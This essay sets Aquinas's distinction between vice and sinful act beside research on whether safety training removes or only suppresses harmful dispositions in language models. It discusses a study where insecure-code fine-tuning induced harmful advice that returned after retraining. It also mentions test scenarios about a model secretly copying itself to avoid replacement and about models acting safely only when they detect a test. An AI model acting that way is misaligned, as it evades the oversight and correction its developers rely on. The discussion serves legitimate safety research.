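# Habit and act in Aquinas, and whether safety training removes harmful dispositions from AI models

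## What does it mean to suppress a behaviour without removing the disposition?

Developers of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, train them further to refuse harmful requests and behave well. This safety training changes what a model does, but it is disputed whether it also removes the tendency to do harm or only keeps that tendency from showing. Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, drew a similar distinction for human beings. He held that a vice is a lasting habit, distinct from the sinful acts that come from it, so a person can stop acting badly and still have the vice. His distinction might explain something about language models too.

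In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) took an ordinary language model and trained it further on code with security holes. The model then began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. To a user who mentioned being bored, it might suggest expired medications. The researchers next trained it on examples of safe answers until the harmful ones had almost stopped. When they trained it on the insecure code again, the harmful answers returned, though less often than at first. This happened with the simplest method they compared. A more elaborate method of their own kept harmful answers rare through the same retraining, so relapse, though common enough to need explaining, is not inevitable.

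The experiment does not quite show that the model had the bad tendency all along. Insecure code had produced the harmful answers the first time, and perhaps it produced them again from scratch.

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, whether or not those conditions ever occur. Sugar, for example, is soluble even if it never touches water. Suppression means that a behaviour no longer appears under ordinary conditions, whatever has happened to the disposition. Removal is the stronger claim that the disposition is gone and that the system is no closer to the behaviour than a matched system that never had it. A disposition that is present but does not show in behaviour is latent. The safe answers in the middle of the experiment establish suppression, but they are compatible with both removal and a latent disposition.

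### How training shapes a model

A language model is a large network of simple processing units, and every connection between units has a strength, a number called a weight. Nobody sets these numbers by hand. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than a hundred experts, when the model makes mistakes in training, an algorithm adjusts the connections to improve its performance. The resulting network therefore partly surprises the people who built it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

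Pretraining comes first and takes the most computing power. Over weeks or months, the model processes billions or trillions of examples and, for text, learns to predict what comes next. Developers filter the data beforehand, which removes some but not all of the harmful content. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but no settled way of dealing with people.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of data. In supervised fine-tuning, the data are examples of the answers that the developers want, and the weights shift to make such answers more likely. Reinforcement learning doesn't require example answers. The model produces outputs, people or a program score them, and the weights shift towards outputs that score well. *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) gives the example of a pretrained model that responds to users with phrases like "that's a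 stupid question". Human evaluators give those responses low ratings, which lead to changes in the weights, and the model comes to produce text closer to what the evaluators prefer. Often a second model, trained to predict human ratings, scores the outputs instead. Safety training uses both techniques.

None of this normally happens when somebody uses the finished model. Its weights stay fixed, and every answer comes from running a new input through them. An assistant that seems to remember a user usually relies on stored notes that the surrounding software adds to its input. Developers may later fine-tune the model and release an update, but that is another round of training.

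A suppressed behaviour can therefore return in two ways. An unusual input can bring it out of a model whose weights have not changed, or further training can change the weights. He and colleagues observed the second kind of return, which is called reactivation. The comparison with people is also limited, because a person who tells a lie becomes slightly more used to lying, while a model's output does not change its weights unless someone later trains the model on it.

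### Knowledge, capability and disposition

A pharmacist knows which doses kill and could poison somebody, but she may have no tendency to do so. Discussions of harmful AI models often confuse the ability to cause harm with the tendency to cause it, and much of the evidence about safety training means little until we distinguish the two.

Knowledge of a harmful subject is the information a model can draw on, such as the biology of a pathogen or the common weaknesses of a type of software. Capability is roughly what a model would usually succeed at if it tried, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) define it in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*. Capability can grow without any new knowledge. For example, a model given a web browser and the means to run programs can carry out things it could previously only describe. Disposition, which researchers mostly call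 "propensity", is what the model tends to do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give the example of a model that knows how to instruct someone in developing a bioweapon but refrains from doing so.

Disposition and capability also behave differently when measured. More capability is better on most tasks, whereas a disposition can be too strong or too weak for the task. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) therefore models a disposition such as risk aversion as a position on a scale, with success likely within a certain band and less likely on either side of it. One test item offers a choice between $10 for certain, an even chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest average payoff, $15. An overly cautious system takes the $10 and a reckless one takes the 1% chance, though both may be able to do the arithmetic. When the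 researchers pushed models from six families towards one extreme or the other, dispositions estimated on one set of tasks predicted behaviour on tasks held back from the estimate. Predictions were better with dispositions and capabilities together than with either alone. This is decent evidence that these systems have dispositions, at least in the modest sense of stable patterns that support predictions. To call these patterns anything like habits in Aquinas's sense would be a much larger claim.

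Safety depends heavily on this third element. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests what models would do if they had dangerous tools, found little connection between a model's general capability and its tendency to act safely under pressure. It also raises the possibility that current training produces largely superficial safety.

Dispositions are hard to observe, and asking a model what it would do is not enough to reveal them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young compare two cases. In one, a model reads a short story about its own impending replacement and must say whether it would secretly copy itself. In the other, a model working inside a company's systems finds the same news in one email among others about lunch plans and a fire safety policy. They argue that the inputs and available actions differ so much that a model's answer to the story is unlikely to represent how it would act at work.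 They grant that their evidence is preliminary.

The distinction matters for experiments on suppression because each of the three can survive without the others. Some researchers use unlearning to try to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, for instance in biosecurity. If the model then relearns the facts unusually fast, that suggests the knowledge was still there in some form, but it is little evidence of whether the model tends to misuse it. A model could also lose a harmful disposition completely and still know everything it knew before.

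### The argument in six steps

The proposal that Aquinas's distinction explains the return of suppressed behaviour can be written as an argument:

1. Habits and acts are distinct. A person can have a habit while performing none of its acts.
2. Stopping the acts does not end the habit.
3. A habit ends only through repeated contrary acts, meaning acts opposed to those the habit inclines one to, such as generous acts by a miser.
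4. Language models have something like habits.
5. Safety training works on a model's acts, that is, on its single outputs.
6. So the harmful disposition survives safety training.

Nobody seems to have published the argument in this form, and it is best read as a reconstruction from ideas that circulate separately. The closest work is Zare (2026), *Functional Emotion Without Character*, which draws on Aristotle's notion of a stable disposition, the source of Aquinas's. Zare argues that a model's outputs under test do not reveal which disposition produced them, because the same safe answer might come from a stable grasp of the relevant value or from sensitivity to the signs of being tested. That supports something like premise 1, but it concerns what tests can show and does not entail that the harmful disposition is still there.

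Other work also bears on premise 4. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes virtues as dispositions that practice and feedback build up in a system's overall policy, its way of choosing actions. Tabaczek, who discusses Aquinas directly in *Virtuous AI?* (2024), allows that a machine might have virtue in a deliberately thin sense, as a stable and reliable disposition to use some power well, but he thinks it highly unlikely that AI could have properly human virtues. Some Thomists are blunter. The Dominican Alejandro Crosthwaite told a conference in Rome in March 2026 that "virtue is not correct output", arguing that a language model has no will and does not deliberate, as Mares reported in *Can AI be a tool for virtue?* If that rules out virtue, it presumably rules out vice too, and premise 4 then has to rest on a looser likeness than Aquinas would have recognised.

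Each premise is tested separately below. Premises 1 to 3 need to be checked against Aquinas's texts to see whether they are faithful to him, with particular care over the word "only" in premise 3. Premise 4 is partly philosophical. Premise 5 and the conclusion depend on experiments.

In premise 5, "works on acts" is ambiguous. It may mean that training *judges* acts, which is true of any method that scores outputs, or that it *changes* only acts, which is false if taken literally. Safety training adjusts the weights of the same network that will produce all later outputs. A filter that detects and blocks harmful text, by contrast, leaves the weights untouched, so the model keeps whatever disposition it had. If safety training worked like that, the conclusion would follow easily. Zare concedes that reinforcement learning from human feedback substantially alters a model's dispositions, and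 attributes the problem to what the training signal rewards. The argument therefore depends on something close to the claim that training changes only acts, perhaps that the changes to the weights are too slight or too local to affect the disposition.

Premises 3 and 5 are also in tension. According to premise 3, only contrary acts can end a habit. But safety training not only stops harmful answers, it also trains the model on many refusals and decent answers, which look very much like contrary acts. A defender of the argument has to explain why these don't end the habit. Perhaps there are too few of them, or perhaps a refusal is the wrong kind of act, as when a miser turns down a chance to cheat his neighbour but has not yet given anything away. Either reply might be right, but neither is in the six steps, and the conclusion does not follow without some such addition.

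### Two directions of concealment

The argument so far has been about harmful dispositions hidden by safety training, but it applies equally to safe ones. A model may acquire a safe disposition first, and later training, whether hostile or careless, may stop it from showing without destroying it. Aquinas counts virtues as habits too, so premises 1 to 3 cover good character as well as bad. In this version, premise 5 has to be about the later training instead of the safety training.

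This second possibility matters in practice to anyone who releases a model that others can retrain. He and colleagues distinguish their problem, removing a fault that developers have already noticed, from earlier work on defences meant to make a model's original good behaviour hard to strip out. If safe dispositions can survive beneath bad behaviour, a corrupted model may be easier to repair than its outputs suggest.

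The insecure-code case fits both descriptions. On one, the insecure code gave the model a harmful disposition, the safe examples hid it, and more insecure code brought it out again. On the other, the model was already disposed to answer decently, the insecure code hid that disposition, the safe examples uncovered it, and more insecure code hid it again. We can't tell from the sequence of good and bad answers which is right, and both could be partly true. Someone who accepts the six steps as a reason for pessimism about safety training should also expect good dispositions to be hard to remove, unless there is some further reason to think that only bad ones last in language models.

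## How does Aquinas distinguish a vice from a sinful act?

Aquinas discusses habits and sins in *The Summa Theologica* (English edition, 1947), a survey of theology that he left unfinished at his death in 1274. Most of the relevant questions are in the First Part of the Second Part, or I-II. Each question has several articles, and each article opens with objections, to which Aquinas replies after giving his own answer. So "q. 49 a. 2 ad 3" means question 49, article 2, reply to the third objection. Aquinas covers habits in general (qq. 49–54) before he turns to sin and to vice, which is a kind of habit, starting at q. 71.

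Aquinas's main source is Aristotle. Boland, in *Aquinas and Simplicius on Dispositions* (2001), quotes Mark Jordan's count that Aristotle is the authority in fifteen of the nineteen articles in qq. 49–54 that cite an authority against the objections.

### Power, habit and act

A power, in Aquinas's sense, is an ability that a living thing has by nature, such as sight, digestion, intellect or will. An act is a single exercise of a power. A habit comes between the two, as Austin illustrates with the piano in *Aquinas on Virtue* (2017). A child who has never had a lesson has the power to learn, but she can only make noise on the keys. After years of practice she has a habit and can play Chopin when she chooses. The act ends when she stops playing, but she keeps the habit.

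Aquinas calls the habit "first act" and its exercise "second act" (q. 49 a. 3 ad 1). "Act" here means being actual rather than doing something. On this view, the pianist has a skill that the child lacks, even when neither is playing, but that skill is still only a potential for the performance.

Many powers work well without habits. In *Question 49. Habits in general, as to their substance* (New Advent's edition), Aquinas argues that a thing needs a habit only if it meets three conditions (a. 4). It must have unrealised potential, it must be able to realise that potential in more than one way, and the result must depend on several factors that can fit together well or badly. God has no unrealised potential and so has no habits. A heavenly body, as Aquinas understood it, can move in only one way, so it needs none either.

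The human will meets all three conditions. It can choose to give money away or to steal it, and nothing in the power itself determines which. A habit inclines it one way. Aquinas concludes that people need habits to settle their powers on the good (q. 49 a. 4 ad 3), but the same openness also makes vice possible. Osborne's *The Definition of Virtue* explains that, for Aquinas, a habit also makes acts consistent, prompt and pleasant. A painter who had to relearn the basics every morning would find the work frustrating.

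In q. 50, *Of the Subject of Habits*, Aquinas considers whether habits can exist in the body, the senses, the intellect, the will, and even the angels. Strictly speaking, habits that govern action belong to the intellect, to the will, and to the bodily desires and emotions so far as these can obey reason. Temperance, for example, shapes the desire for food and drink. Aquinas denies full habits to trained animals, because they have no will with which to use them.

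That last point depends on a phrase Aquinas takes from Averroes, the twelfth-century commentator on Aristotle: a habit is that by which we act when we will. Austin's answer to the worry that this would make a generous person generous only when she felt like it is that moral habits shape the will itself. She does not decide each time whether to be generous, because the habit has already affected what she finds worth choosing. It still doesn't force her. She can have the habit of generosity, see a friend in need, and choose to give nothing.

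Aquinas also thinks that a habit is a cause of the acts that come from it (q. 71 a. 3 ad 3). Osborne mentions two early fourteenth-century philosophers who disagreed, Peter Aureol and Durandus of Saint-Pourçain. They held that powers, not habits, cause human acts. If they were right, a man could have the vice of greed, but his greed would not cause his thefts. Anyone who wants to explain bad behaviour by a hidden habit therefore has to agree with Aquinas that habits cause acts.

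### Habitus and dispositio

Aquinas follows Aristotle in describing a habit (*habitus*) as a quality that is difficult to change. He uses the word *dispositio* in both a broad and a narrow sense (q. 49 a. 2 ad 3). In the broad sense, every habit is a kind of *dispositio*. In the narrow sense, the word means a quality like a habit but easily lost.

Aquinas gives two accounts of how a loose disposition differs from a habit. In the first, they differ in degree. Someone who has half learned geometry has a loose disposition towards it, which becomes a habit with more study, "just as a boy becomes a man". In the second, they differ in kind. Health and sickness are by nature easy to lose because they depend on causes that change, while knowledge and virtue are by nature hard to lose. A disposition like health or sickness never becomes a habit in the proper sense, even if a particular illness happens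 to persist.

In question 49 Aquinas says that a difference in kind between habit and disposition seems closer to what Aristotle meant. But Osborne points out that Aquinas usually treats the difference as one of degree in his other writings, and again later in I-II. If the difference is one of degree, a man who has told a few profitable lies has the beginnings of a vice, and how hard it will be to get rid of depends on how far it has developed. If it is one of kind, we first have to know what sort of quality he has. On either account, a tendency that disappears after a little correction was probably not a habit in the strict sense, so we can't assume that every bad tendency is as lasting as Aquinas thinks vices are.

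Scholars disagree about how to translate *habitus*. "Habit" is traditional, but it now suggests something automatic. Austin traces this to the psychologist William James, who thought that habit reduces our conscious attention to our actions, and notes that psychologists today treat automatic response as a main sign that a habit has formed. A person who drives to the office on a Saturday by mistake has a habit in this modern sense, but Aquinas would not call it a *habitus*, because her reason and will have hardly any part in it. Osborne keeps the word "habit" but repeats the theologian Servais Pinckaers's warning that it may make readers think of reflexes or conditioning. Aquinas had another word for conditioning, *consuetudo*, or custom.

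Anthony Kenny, who translated these questions in 1964, chose "disposition" for *habitus* and "state" for *dispositio*. Boland follows him, admitting that the choice may confuse people but thinking that it preserves Aristotle's contrast between *hexis*, a lasting quality such as a virtue or skill, and *diathesis*, a passing condition such as being hot or ill.

Kenny's version avoids the suggestion of reflexes, but philosophers now use "disposition" for things like the solubility of sugar. Sugar dissolves whenever the conditions are right, whereas a person with a *habitus* can be in exactly the situation that calls for it and not use it. Neither word is quite right, but "habit" is perhaps safer as long as readers don't take it to mean a reflex.

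### How habits form and grow

People acquire most habits by acting. *Whether a habit can be caused by one act* (q. 51 a. 3, in CCEL's edition) opens with three reasons to think that a single act might be enough to cause a habit. One proof can give us knowledge of its conclusion, one very intense act might have the same effect as many weak ones, and a person can fall ill or recover through a single act.

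Aquinas accepts that a single act can produce some habits. A conclusive proof can give the intellect knowledge at once, though most of us need repetition to remember it, and a powerful medicine can restore health at once. Moral habits take longer because reason has to win over desires that many things attract. He compares this to fire, which has to drive out the qualities in its fuel that resist it before the fuel ignites. Someone who decides once to tell an awkward truth follows reason on that occasion, but her desires may not yet lean towards honesty in most cases, as the virtue requires.

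Aquinas does not include repetition in his definition of a habit, however. He believes that God gives people some habits directly, without any practice (q. 51 a. 4), and Austin suggests that this is one reason for the omission. Whether a person has a habit depends on how she is now, not on how she came to be that way.

Whether a further act strengthens an existing habit depends, according to q. 52 a. 3, on how intense the act is compared with the habit. An act at least as intense as the habit either strengthens it or prepares it to grow. Growth usually takes many such acts, just as an animal does not get bigger with every mouthful. An act less intense than the habit prepares it to decline. So a generous man who keeps giving, but grudgingly and less than he could, may be on the way to becoming less generous.

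This claim is surprising, since one would expect any exercise of a habit to help maintain it. It is also hard to test. Boland asks what the intensity of a habit means, and observes that Aquinas seems to rely here on a fairly simple physical analogy. Osborne adds that Aquinas wrote very little about how habits develop. The theory therefore predicts the direction of change but offers no way to measure a habit's strength independently of the acts the habit is supposed to explain.

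The acts that build a habit are of the same kind as the acts that later come from it, but Aquinas says they differ as the incomplete differs from the complete (q. 78 a. 2 ad 2). Someone still forming a habit of lying may tell the same lie as a habitual liar, but the habitual liar tells it readily and with some enjoyment. A listener who heard only the words might not notice the difference.

### Vice and sin

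For Aquinas, a vice is a bad habit and a sin is a bad act. He treats vice as contrary to virtue, and sin as contrary to the good act that virtue aims at (q. 71 a. 1). A vice is bad because it does not suit the nature of the thing that has it. Human beings are by nature rational, so a human vice is a lasting inclination against reason (a. 2).

Aquinas allows that a person can also sin by omission, without any act at all (a. 5). He gives the example of a man who ought to be in church at a certain hour and does not think about it. The man has done nothing, inwardly or outwardly, but he may be at fault, provided the cause of the lapse was within his control. Vice therefore differs from sin in being a lasting quality rather than something a person does or culpably fails to do on a particular occasion.

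Aquinas argues in q. 71 a. 3 that a sinful act is worse than a vice. Most modern readers would probably disagree, and they can find good reasons in the article's objections, which point out that a vice lasts longer than any sin, leads to many sins, and causes them. Aquinas reasons that doing good is better than merely being able to do it, and that doing evil is likewise more blameworthy than merely being able to. A habit stands between the ability and the act, so a bad habit is less bad than a bad act. We also call a habit bad only because of the acts it inclines people towards, so the badness belongs mainly to the acts. He adds that we may justly punish a man for a vicious act, but not for a vicious habit that never leads to one.

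In his replies to the objections, Aquinas concedes that a vice lasts longer than a sinful act and is worse in that respect. A vice also contains many sins, but only "virtually", meaning that it has the power to produce them. He is ranking vice and sin by how bad they are in themselves, not by how much trouble they are likely to cause. Nothing in the article makes it unreasonable to prefer a treasurer who once took money in a crisis to a thoroughly greedy one who has never had the opportunity to steal.

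In the next article, Aquinas considers whether a person can sin and still have the virtue the sin violates. A hot thing necessarily heats its surroundings, he argues, but a habit in the soul does not produce its act by necessity, so a person may leave it unused or even act against it. Since one act does not create an acquired habit, one act does not destroy it either, and a temperate woman who gets drunk once is still temperate.

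Aquinas makes an exception for virtues that God gives directly. These depend on charity, the love of God, and a single mortal sin drives charity out. The virtues that people acquire by practice don't all depend on one thing in this way, so no single sin, even a mortal one, removes them.

The same reasoning must apply to vices, because Aquinas bases it on habits in general. A miser who performs one generous act is still a miser. But in his reply to the second objection, Aquinas says that vice excludes virtue, just as a sinful act excludes a virtuous one. A person can have a virtue and still sin, or have a vice and still do a good deed, but she cannot be both generous and miserly by habit. If language models were like people in this respect, a model could not have a harmful habit and the opposite safe habit, both fully formed, at the same time. Aquinas applies this rule here only to full habits,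 not to loose dispositions.

### Having a vice and acting from it

Aquinas holds that a vicious person's wrong acts do not always come from the vice. In q. 78, *Malice as a Cause of Sin*, he writes, "Sinning while having a habit is not the same as sinning from a habit" (a. 2). A greedy man may take somebody's coat because he mistakes it for his own, or smash a rival's window in a rage. He has the vice of greed in both cases, but he takes the coat out of ignorance and smashes the window out of passion.

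Aquinas writes that a person with a bad habit can also do some good, because the habit does not completely corrupt his reason. A greedy man, for example, may pay for a stranger's meal. This does not show that he is cured, since a person can choose whether to use a habit.

When a person acts from a vice, he sins from what Aquinas calls fixed malice, which means that he prefers a lesser good, such as money or pleasure, to a greater one and knowingly accepts the loss. He does not want evil for its own sake, and would happily have the pleasure without the wrongdoing if he could (a. 1 ad 2). Because the vice has become a kind of second nature, what suits it seems attractive to him, and he enjoys acting on it. Aquinas considers such sins worse than sins of passion because the wrong movement comes from the will itself, it lasts longer because a passion soon fades, and the person is mistaken about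 what to aim for (a. 4).

Even regret doesn't reliably show whether a sin came from a vice. When people with vices are not using the habit, they are sometimes sorry for what they have done, but Aquinas adds that most of them regret some inconvenience the sin has brought them rather than the sin itself (a. 2 ad 3).

The first premise of the six-step argument, that habits and acts are distinct, is therefore faithful to Aquinas. The second, that stopping the acts does not end the habit, holds at least for short periods. Aquinas discusses the effect of long disuse separately, in q. 53.

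### Four people offered too much wine

Suppose a host offers four dinner guests another glass of wine, which would be one too many for each of them. Aquinas has a term for each guest. He discusses continence and incontinence in II-II, qq. 155–156, drawing on Book VII of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*.

| Guest | Judgement | Desire | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperate | Another glass would be wrong | In line with the judgement | Declines easily |
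| Continent | Another glass would be wrong | Strongly in favour of drinking | Declines after a struggle |
| Incontinent | Another glass would be wrong | Strongly in favour of drinking | Gives way and drinks |
| Intemperate | The pleasure is worth having anyway | In line with the choice | Drinks by settled preference |

The temperate guest and the continent guest do the same thing, but they differ inwardly. The temperate guest's desires have come to follow her reason, so no strong craving arises. The continent guest has strong desires that oppose his reason, and he resists them. Aquinas therefore says that continence has something of virtue about it but falls short of true virtue (q. 155 a. 1), and he ranks temperance above it (a. 4). Osborne reports that Aquinas, in his early commentary on the *Sentences* (a standard theology textbook of the time), also says that people can perform the kinds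 of acts that belong to a virtue without having the habit, but with difficulty and without pleasure.

Inwardly, the continent guest has more in common with the incontinent one. Both want the wine badly, and both intend, when calm, not to drink too much. They differ in what they choose, so Aquinas places continence in the will rather than in the desires (q. 155 a. 3). If we knew only what the two men wanted and what they thought right, we could not predict which of them would drink too much.

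An incontinent man and an intemperate man may both drink too much, but the incontinent man regrets it as soon as the craving passes, while the intemperate man is pleased because drinking has become natural to him (q. 156 a. 3). The intemperate man may know that drunkenness is bad and still think the pleasure worth it. Following Aristotle, Aquinas compares intemperance to a chronic disease and incontinence to one that comes and goes (I-II, q. 78 a. 4). Aristotle also compares the incontinent man to a city that ignores its good laws, and the wicked man to a city that follows bad ones.

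A person with a latent vice has the vice but is behaving well. None of the four guests is such a person, but the intemperate guest would be if his employer were sitting opposite him and he refused a drink. He has no objection to getting drunk and would refuse only to avoid being seen, so he would accept a drink once his employer went home. The continent man also wants to drink and doesn't, but he does not have the vice of intemperance, because his judgement is sound and his will holds to it. He only has desires that he has to fight.

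For Aquinas, a person who sins once a restraint is removed does not necessarily have a vice. In q. 78 a. 3 he describes people who avoid a sin only because they hope for heaven or fear hell. If they lose that hope or fear, they sin without resistance, and he insists that they may do this without having a bad habit, although something in them is already out of order. So if a guest refuses wine until his employer leaves and then drinks, he is doing what we should expect of someone with a hidden vice, but by Aquinas's account this does not prove that he already had one.

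## How does Aquinas think a vice is lost?

Aquinas thinks that a habit can weaken or end in several ways, some of which don't require repeated contrary acts. The third premise of the six-step argument depends on a common summary of his view, that a habit ends only when a person repeatedly acts against it. This summary has some basis in his texts. In *Question 53. How habits are corrupted or diminished* (New Advent's edition), he cites Aristotle's view that contrary acts destroy virtues. But he cites it as an authority against the objections, before giving his own answer, which is broader.

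### Contrary judgements and contrary acts

For Aquinas, a habit is a kind of form, something that makes its possessor a certain way, as whiteness makes a wall white. A form can perish directly, when its contrary drives it out, or indirectly, when the thing that has it perishes (q. 53 a. 1). Health, for instance, is lost directly when an animal falls ill and indirectly when it dies.

Some habits have no contrary. Aquinas thinks neither forgetting nor deception can take away our grasp of the most basic principles of thought and action, such as that we should do good and avoid evil. But we can lose knowledge that we reach by reasoning, as when a student who has understood a proof later accepts a false premise or falls for a bad argument.

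Aquinas holds that moral virtues and vices are habits of desire, which form because reason can move desire. He concludes that a contrary judgement of reason can also destroy them directly, by moving desire the other way, "whether through ignorance, passion or deliberate choice". He does not mention repetition in this answer.

In *Quaestiones Disputatae de Virtutibus*, a series of disputed questions on the virtues, Aquinas writes that a single act does not remove an acquired vice (a. 9 ad 5). This counts against reading question 53 to mean that a miser could cure himself by changing his mind. Aquinas also explains in the disputed questions that desire takes on a settled inclination when reason repeatedly moves it the same way. The two texts are consistent if the contrary judgement opposes the vice and repeated acts gradually bring the miser's desires into line with that judgement. Aquinas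 probably means this, though he doesn't spell it out in question 53.

If so, an act that only looks contrary to a vice may do little to remove it. A miser whose bank sends his money to a charity by mistake does not become more generous. A harder case is the dinner guest who refuses wine only because his employer is watching. Aquinas holds that a man who fornicates in order to steal formally commits an act of avarice (*De Virtutibus*, a. 10 ad 10). By the same reasoning, the guest's refusal seems to be an act of ambition or caution rather than temperance, and it may not oppose his intemperance at all.

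But it may be normal to start with bad motives. Sherwin (2009), in *Infused Virtue and the Effects of Acquired Vice*, describes how Aquinas thinks people acquire virtues. At first they do what virtue demands because somebody will discipline them if they don't, and only gradually do they come to enjoy it and to imitate people they admire. On this account, the guest's refusals could eventually help him, provided his reasons for refusing changed.

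Whether a refusal counts as a contrary act also depends on the vice. According to Aquinas, when a passion pushes us towards something, as the desire for drink does, virtue is mainly a matter of holding back. When a passion makes us retreat, as fear does, virtue means standing firm. Refusing a drink for the right reason is therefore what temperance requires, whereas a miser has to learn to give as well as to restrain his desire for money.

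### Hard to remove, but removable

One objection in article 1 is that a habit is like a second nature, and a thing can't lose its nature while it still exists. Aquinas replies that a habit resembles a nature but falls short of one, so people can lose it, though with difficulty. *De Virtutibus* contrasts human desire with a stone, which never gets used to going up however often someone throws it into the air. Human desire has no such fixed direction, so a man who has got used to lying can get used to telling the truth.

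Aquinas never suggests that a vice might become too strong to remove. In his discussion of penance, he argues that no living person is beyond repentance, because the human will can still turn towards good or evil (III q. 86 a. 1). He says that only demons and the damned cannot repent.

In another reply in the same article, Aquinas distinguishes destroying a habit from obstructing its use (q. 53 a. 1 ad 3). A scholar who knows geometry may be too ill to follow a proof, since thinking relies on the imagination and other powers that depend on the body. The illness obstructs the act of knowing but leaves intact what Aquinas calls the root of the habit, which false reasoning can destroy. He adds that virtue can be lost in a similar way. He does not apply the point about illness to vice, but it seems to carry over. For example, a burglar who stops stealing because he has broken his leg may be as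 greedy as before.

This distinction is close to the modern one between suppression and removal. Aquinas makes it in passing, while discussing whether a soul can lose what it knows. It also raises the question of whether any given method of correction changes the root of the habit or only hinders the acts.

### Weakening

In Article 2, Aquinas answers the objection that a habit can't weaken because it is a simple form, which a person has either completely or not at all. He agrees that the form itself doesn't shrink, but says a person can share in it more or less, just as one wall can be whiter than another although whiteness itself is always the same.

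A person can also have a habit that covers more or fewer things. The commentary *Habitude XII* (2025) illustrates the difference with knowledge, since someone may know fewer things than before or know the same things less well. Aquinas gives no example involving vice. A miser could presumably become less attached to money in general, or stay just as attached to it but stop cheating his own family.

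Aquinas thinks that whatever destroys a habit also weakens it, because weakening is "the road which leads to its corruption". A vice can therefore be weakened without being lost. A man who has practised generosity for a year may be much less greedy than he was and still be, on the whole, a miser.

A vice may weaken without any contrary acts. Aquinas holds as a general rule that acts less intense than a habit prepare it to decline. This rule should apply to a gambler who keeps betting but with less and less interest. His bets would then help to end the vice, even though none of them is contrary to it. Aquinas does not discuss such a case, and the half-hearted bets may be only a symptom of the decline rather than a cause.

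### Does a vice fade when nobody acts on it?

In article 3, Aquinas asks whether merely ceasing to act can weaken or destroy a habit. There are quite good objections to the idea that it can. White paint does not become less white when nobody looks at it, and change needs a cause, but ceasing to act is not a force. Yet people do forget what they never use, and Aristotle observed that many friendships end because the friends stop seeing each other.

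Aquinas distinguishes a direct cause, such as a fire heating a room, from an indirect cause that removes an obstacle, such as a person opening a sluice gate to let water through. Ceasing to act damages a habit indirectly, because the habit's own acts had been holding back something that would damage it. He grants that even a hot object would lose its heat by ceasing to give heat if this allowed the cold around it to increase.

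His main example is moral virtue. A temperate woman uses her virtue to moderate her desires. If she stops, her appetites and outside influences will lead to desires and actions that go beyond what is reasonable, and these wear the virtue away. Something similar happens to knowledge. Stray images and ideas arise in the imagination, and a person who no longer exercises her judgement stops correcting them. *Habitude XII* notes that the speed of the loss depends on the opposing forces and on how far the person is exposed to them.

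Aquinas's worked examples in the article are virtue and knowledge, so applying his argument to vice requires an inference. He limits his conclusion to habits that contrary influences gradually undermine and that need their own acts to protect them. If vices are among these, abstaining weakens a vice only when contrary influences are also acting on it.

Imagine two gamblers who each go two years without placing a bet. One works at a remote weather station where nobody gambles or mentions gambling. The other stays at home, where he has to look at his debts every month and spends his evenings with his children. Although both men have abstained for the same time, Article 3 gives us some reason to expect that the second man's vice has weakened, and none to expect that the first man's has. The first man may well gamble again as soon as he returns.

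An unused vice such as intemperance might also last longer than an unused virtue. Aquinas says that unused virtues erode, largely through the pull of bodily desire, and that pull favours intemperance. But a vicious person still has influences that oppose his vice. Aquinas thinks that nobody can lose their grasp of the basic principle that they should do good, and that vice does not completely corrupt a person's reason. Aquinas does not say how much these influences weaken a vice when left to themselves.

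A period of good behaviour can involve more than cessation. Someone who turns down a bet because he now thinks gambling is wrong is performing an act of will against his vice, whereas the man at the weather station has had no bets to turn down.

If a language model has habits at all, the ones it doesn't use are an extreme example of idle habits. Its weights stay fixed in ordinary use, so a harmful disposition would not wear down even if no user triggered it for a year.

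The second premise of the six-step argument, that stopping the acts does not end the habit, is therefore true if it means that stopping is not enough by itself. But a vice may still fade while a person is not acting on it.

### The converted sinner

A person who changes all at once is a strange case for Aquinas's theory. Theologians call virtues that God gives directly "infused" and those that come from practice "acquired". In *Question 65. The connection of virtues* (New Advent's edition), Aquinas argues that God infuses all the moral virtues together with charity (a. 3). A man who has been drinking heavily for years may repent and have infused temperance from that moment.

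Aquinas thinks contrary dispositions left over from past acts can make it difficult to exercise an infused virtue that a person really has (q. 65 a. 3 ad 2). He is answering an objection about sincere converts. A person with a virtue acts on it easily and with pleasure, but many converts find good behaviour hard and don't enjoy it, so they seem to have charity and lack the other virtues. Aquinas replies that a habit can be difficult to use, as when someone who knows a science struggles to think about it because he is sleepy or unwell. The standard English translation has "ordinary dispositions" for "contrary dispositions", which is probably a misprint, since the Latin is *dispositiones contrarias*.

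The repeated acts that build an acquired virtue also remove the contrary dispositions, so by the time a person has acquired temperance through practice, most of the inclinations against it are gone. Infused virtue comes before any such practice, so the old inclinations are still there to oppose it.

*De Virtutibus* contains a sharper version of the problem (a. 10 obj. 16). A vice takes many acts to form, and a single act does not destroy it. Yet one act of contrition, meaning sorrow for sin out of love for God, brings grace and all the infused virtues. The convert would then have temperance and intemperance at the same time, which Aquinas considers impossible. He replies that contrition does destroy the vice, through the power of grace rather than by its own strength. What remains of the intemperance is a disposition "on the way to corruption" rather than a habit. It can exist alongside the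 new virtue because a mere disposition is not the contrary of a complete habit.

This reply depends on the difference between a habit and a loose disposition. Without that difference, Aquinas would have to deny either that converts receive virtues at once or that virtue and vice exclude each other. He thinks that passions inclining the convert to evil may still trouble him but no longer rule him (a. 10 ad 14), so on his view the disposition that remains is not just the vice under a new name.

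According to Aquinas, a person with acquired virtue feels the struggle against sinful desire less, because he has got used to resisting, though he will occasionally fail. A person with infused virtue may feel the struggle intensely but never gives in as long as the virtue lasts. It is hard to see what behaviour could count against this second claim, because Aquinas also holds that a mortal sin removes the infused virtues. If a convert gives way in a serious matter, Aquinas can say that he had lost the virtue.

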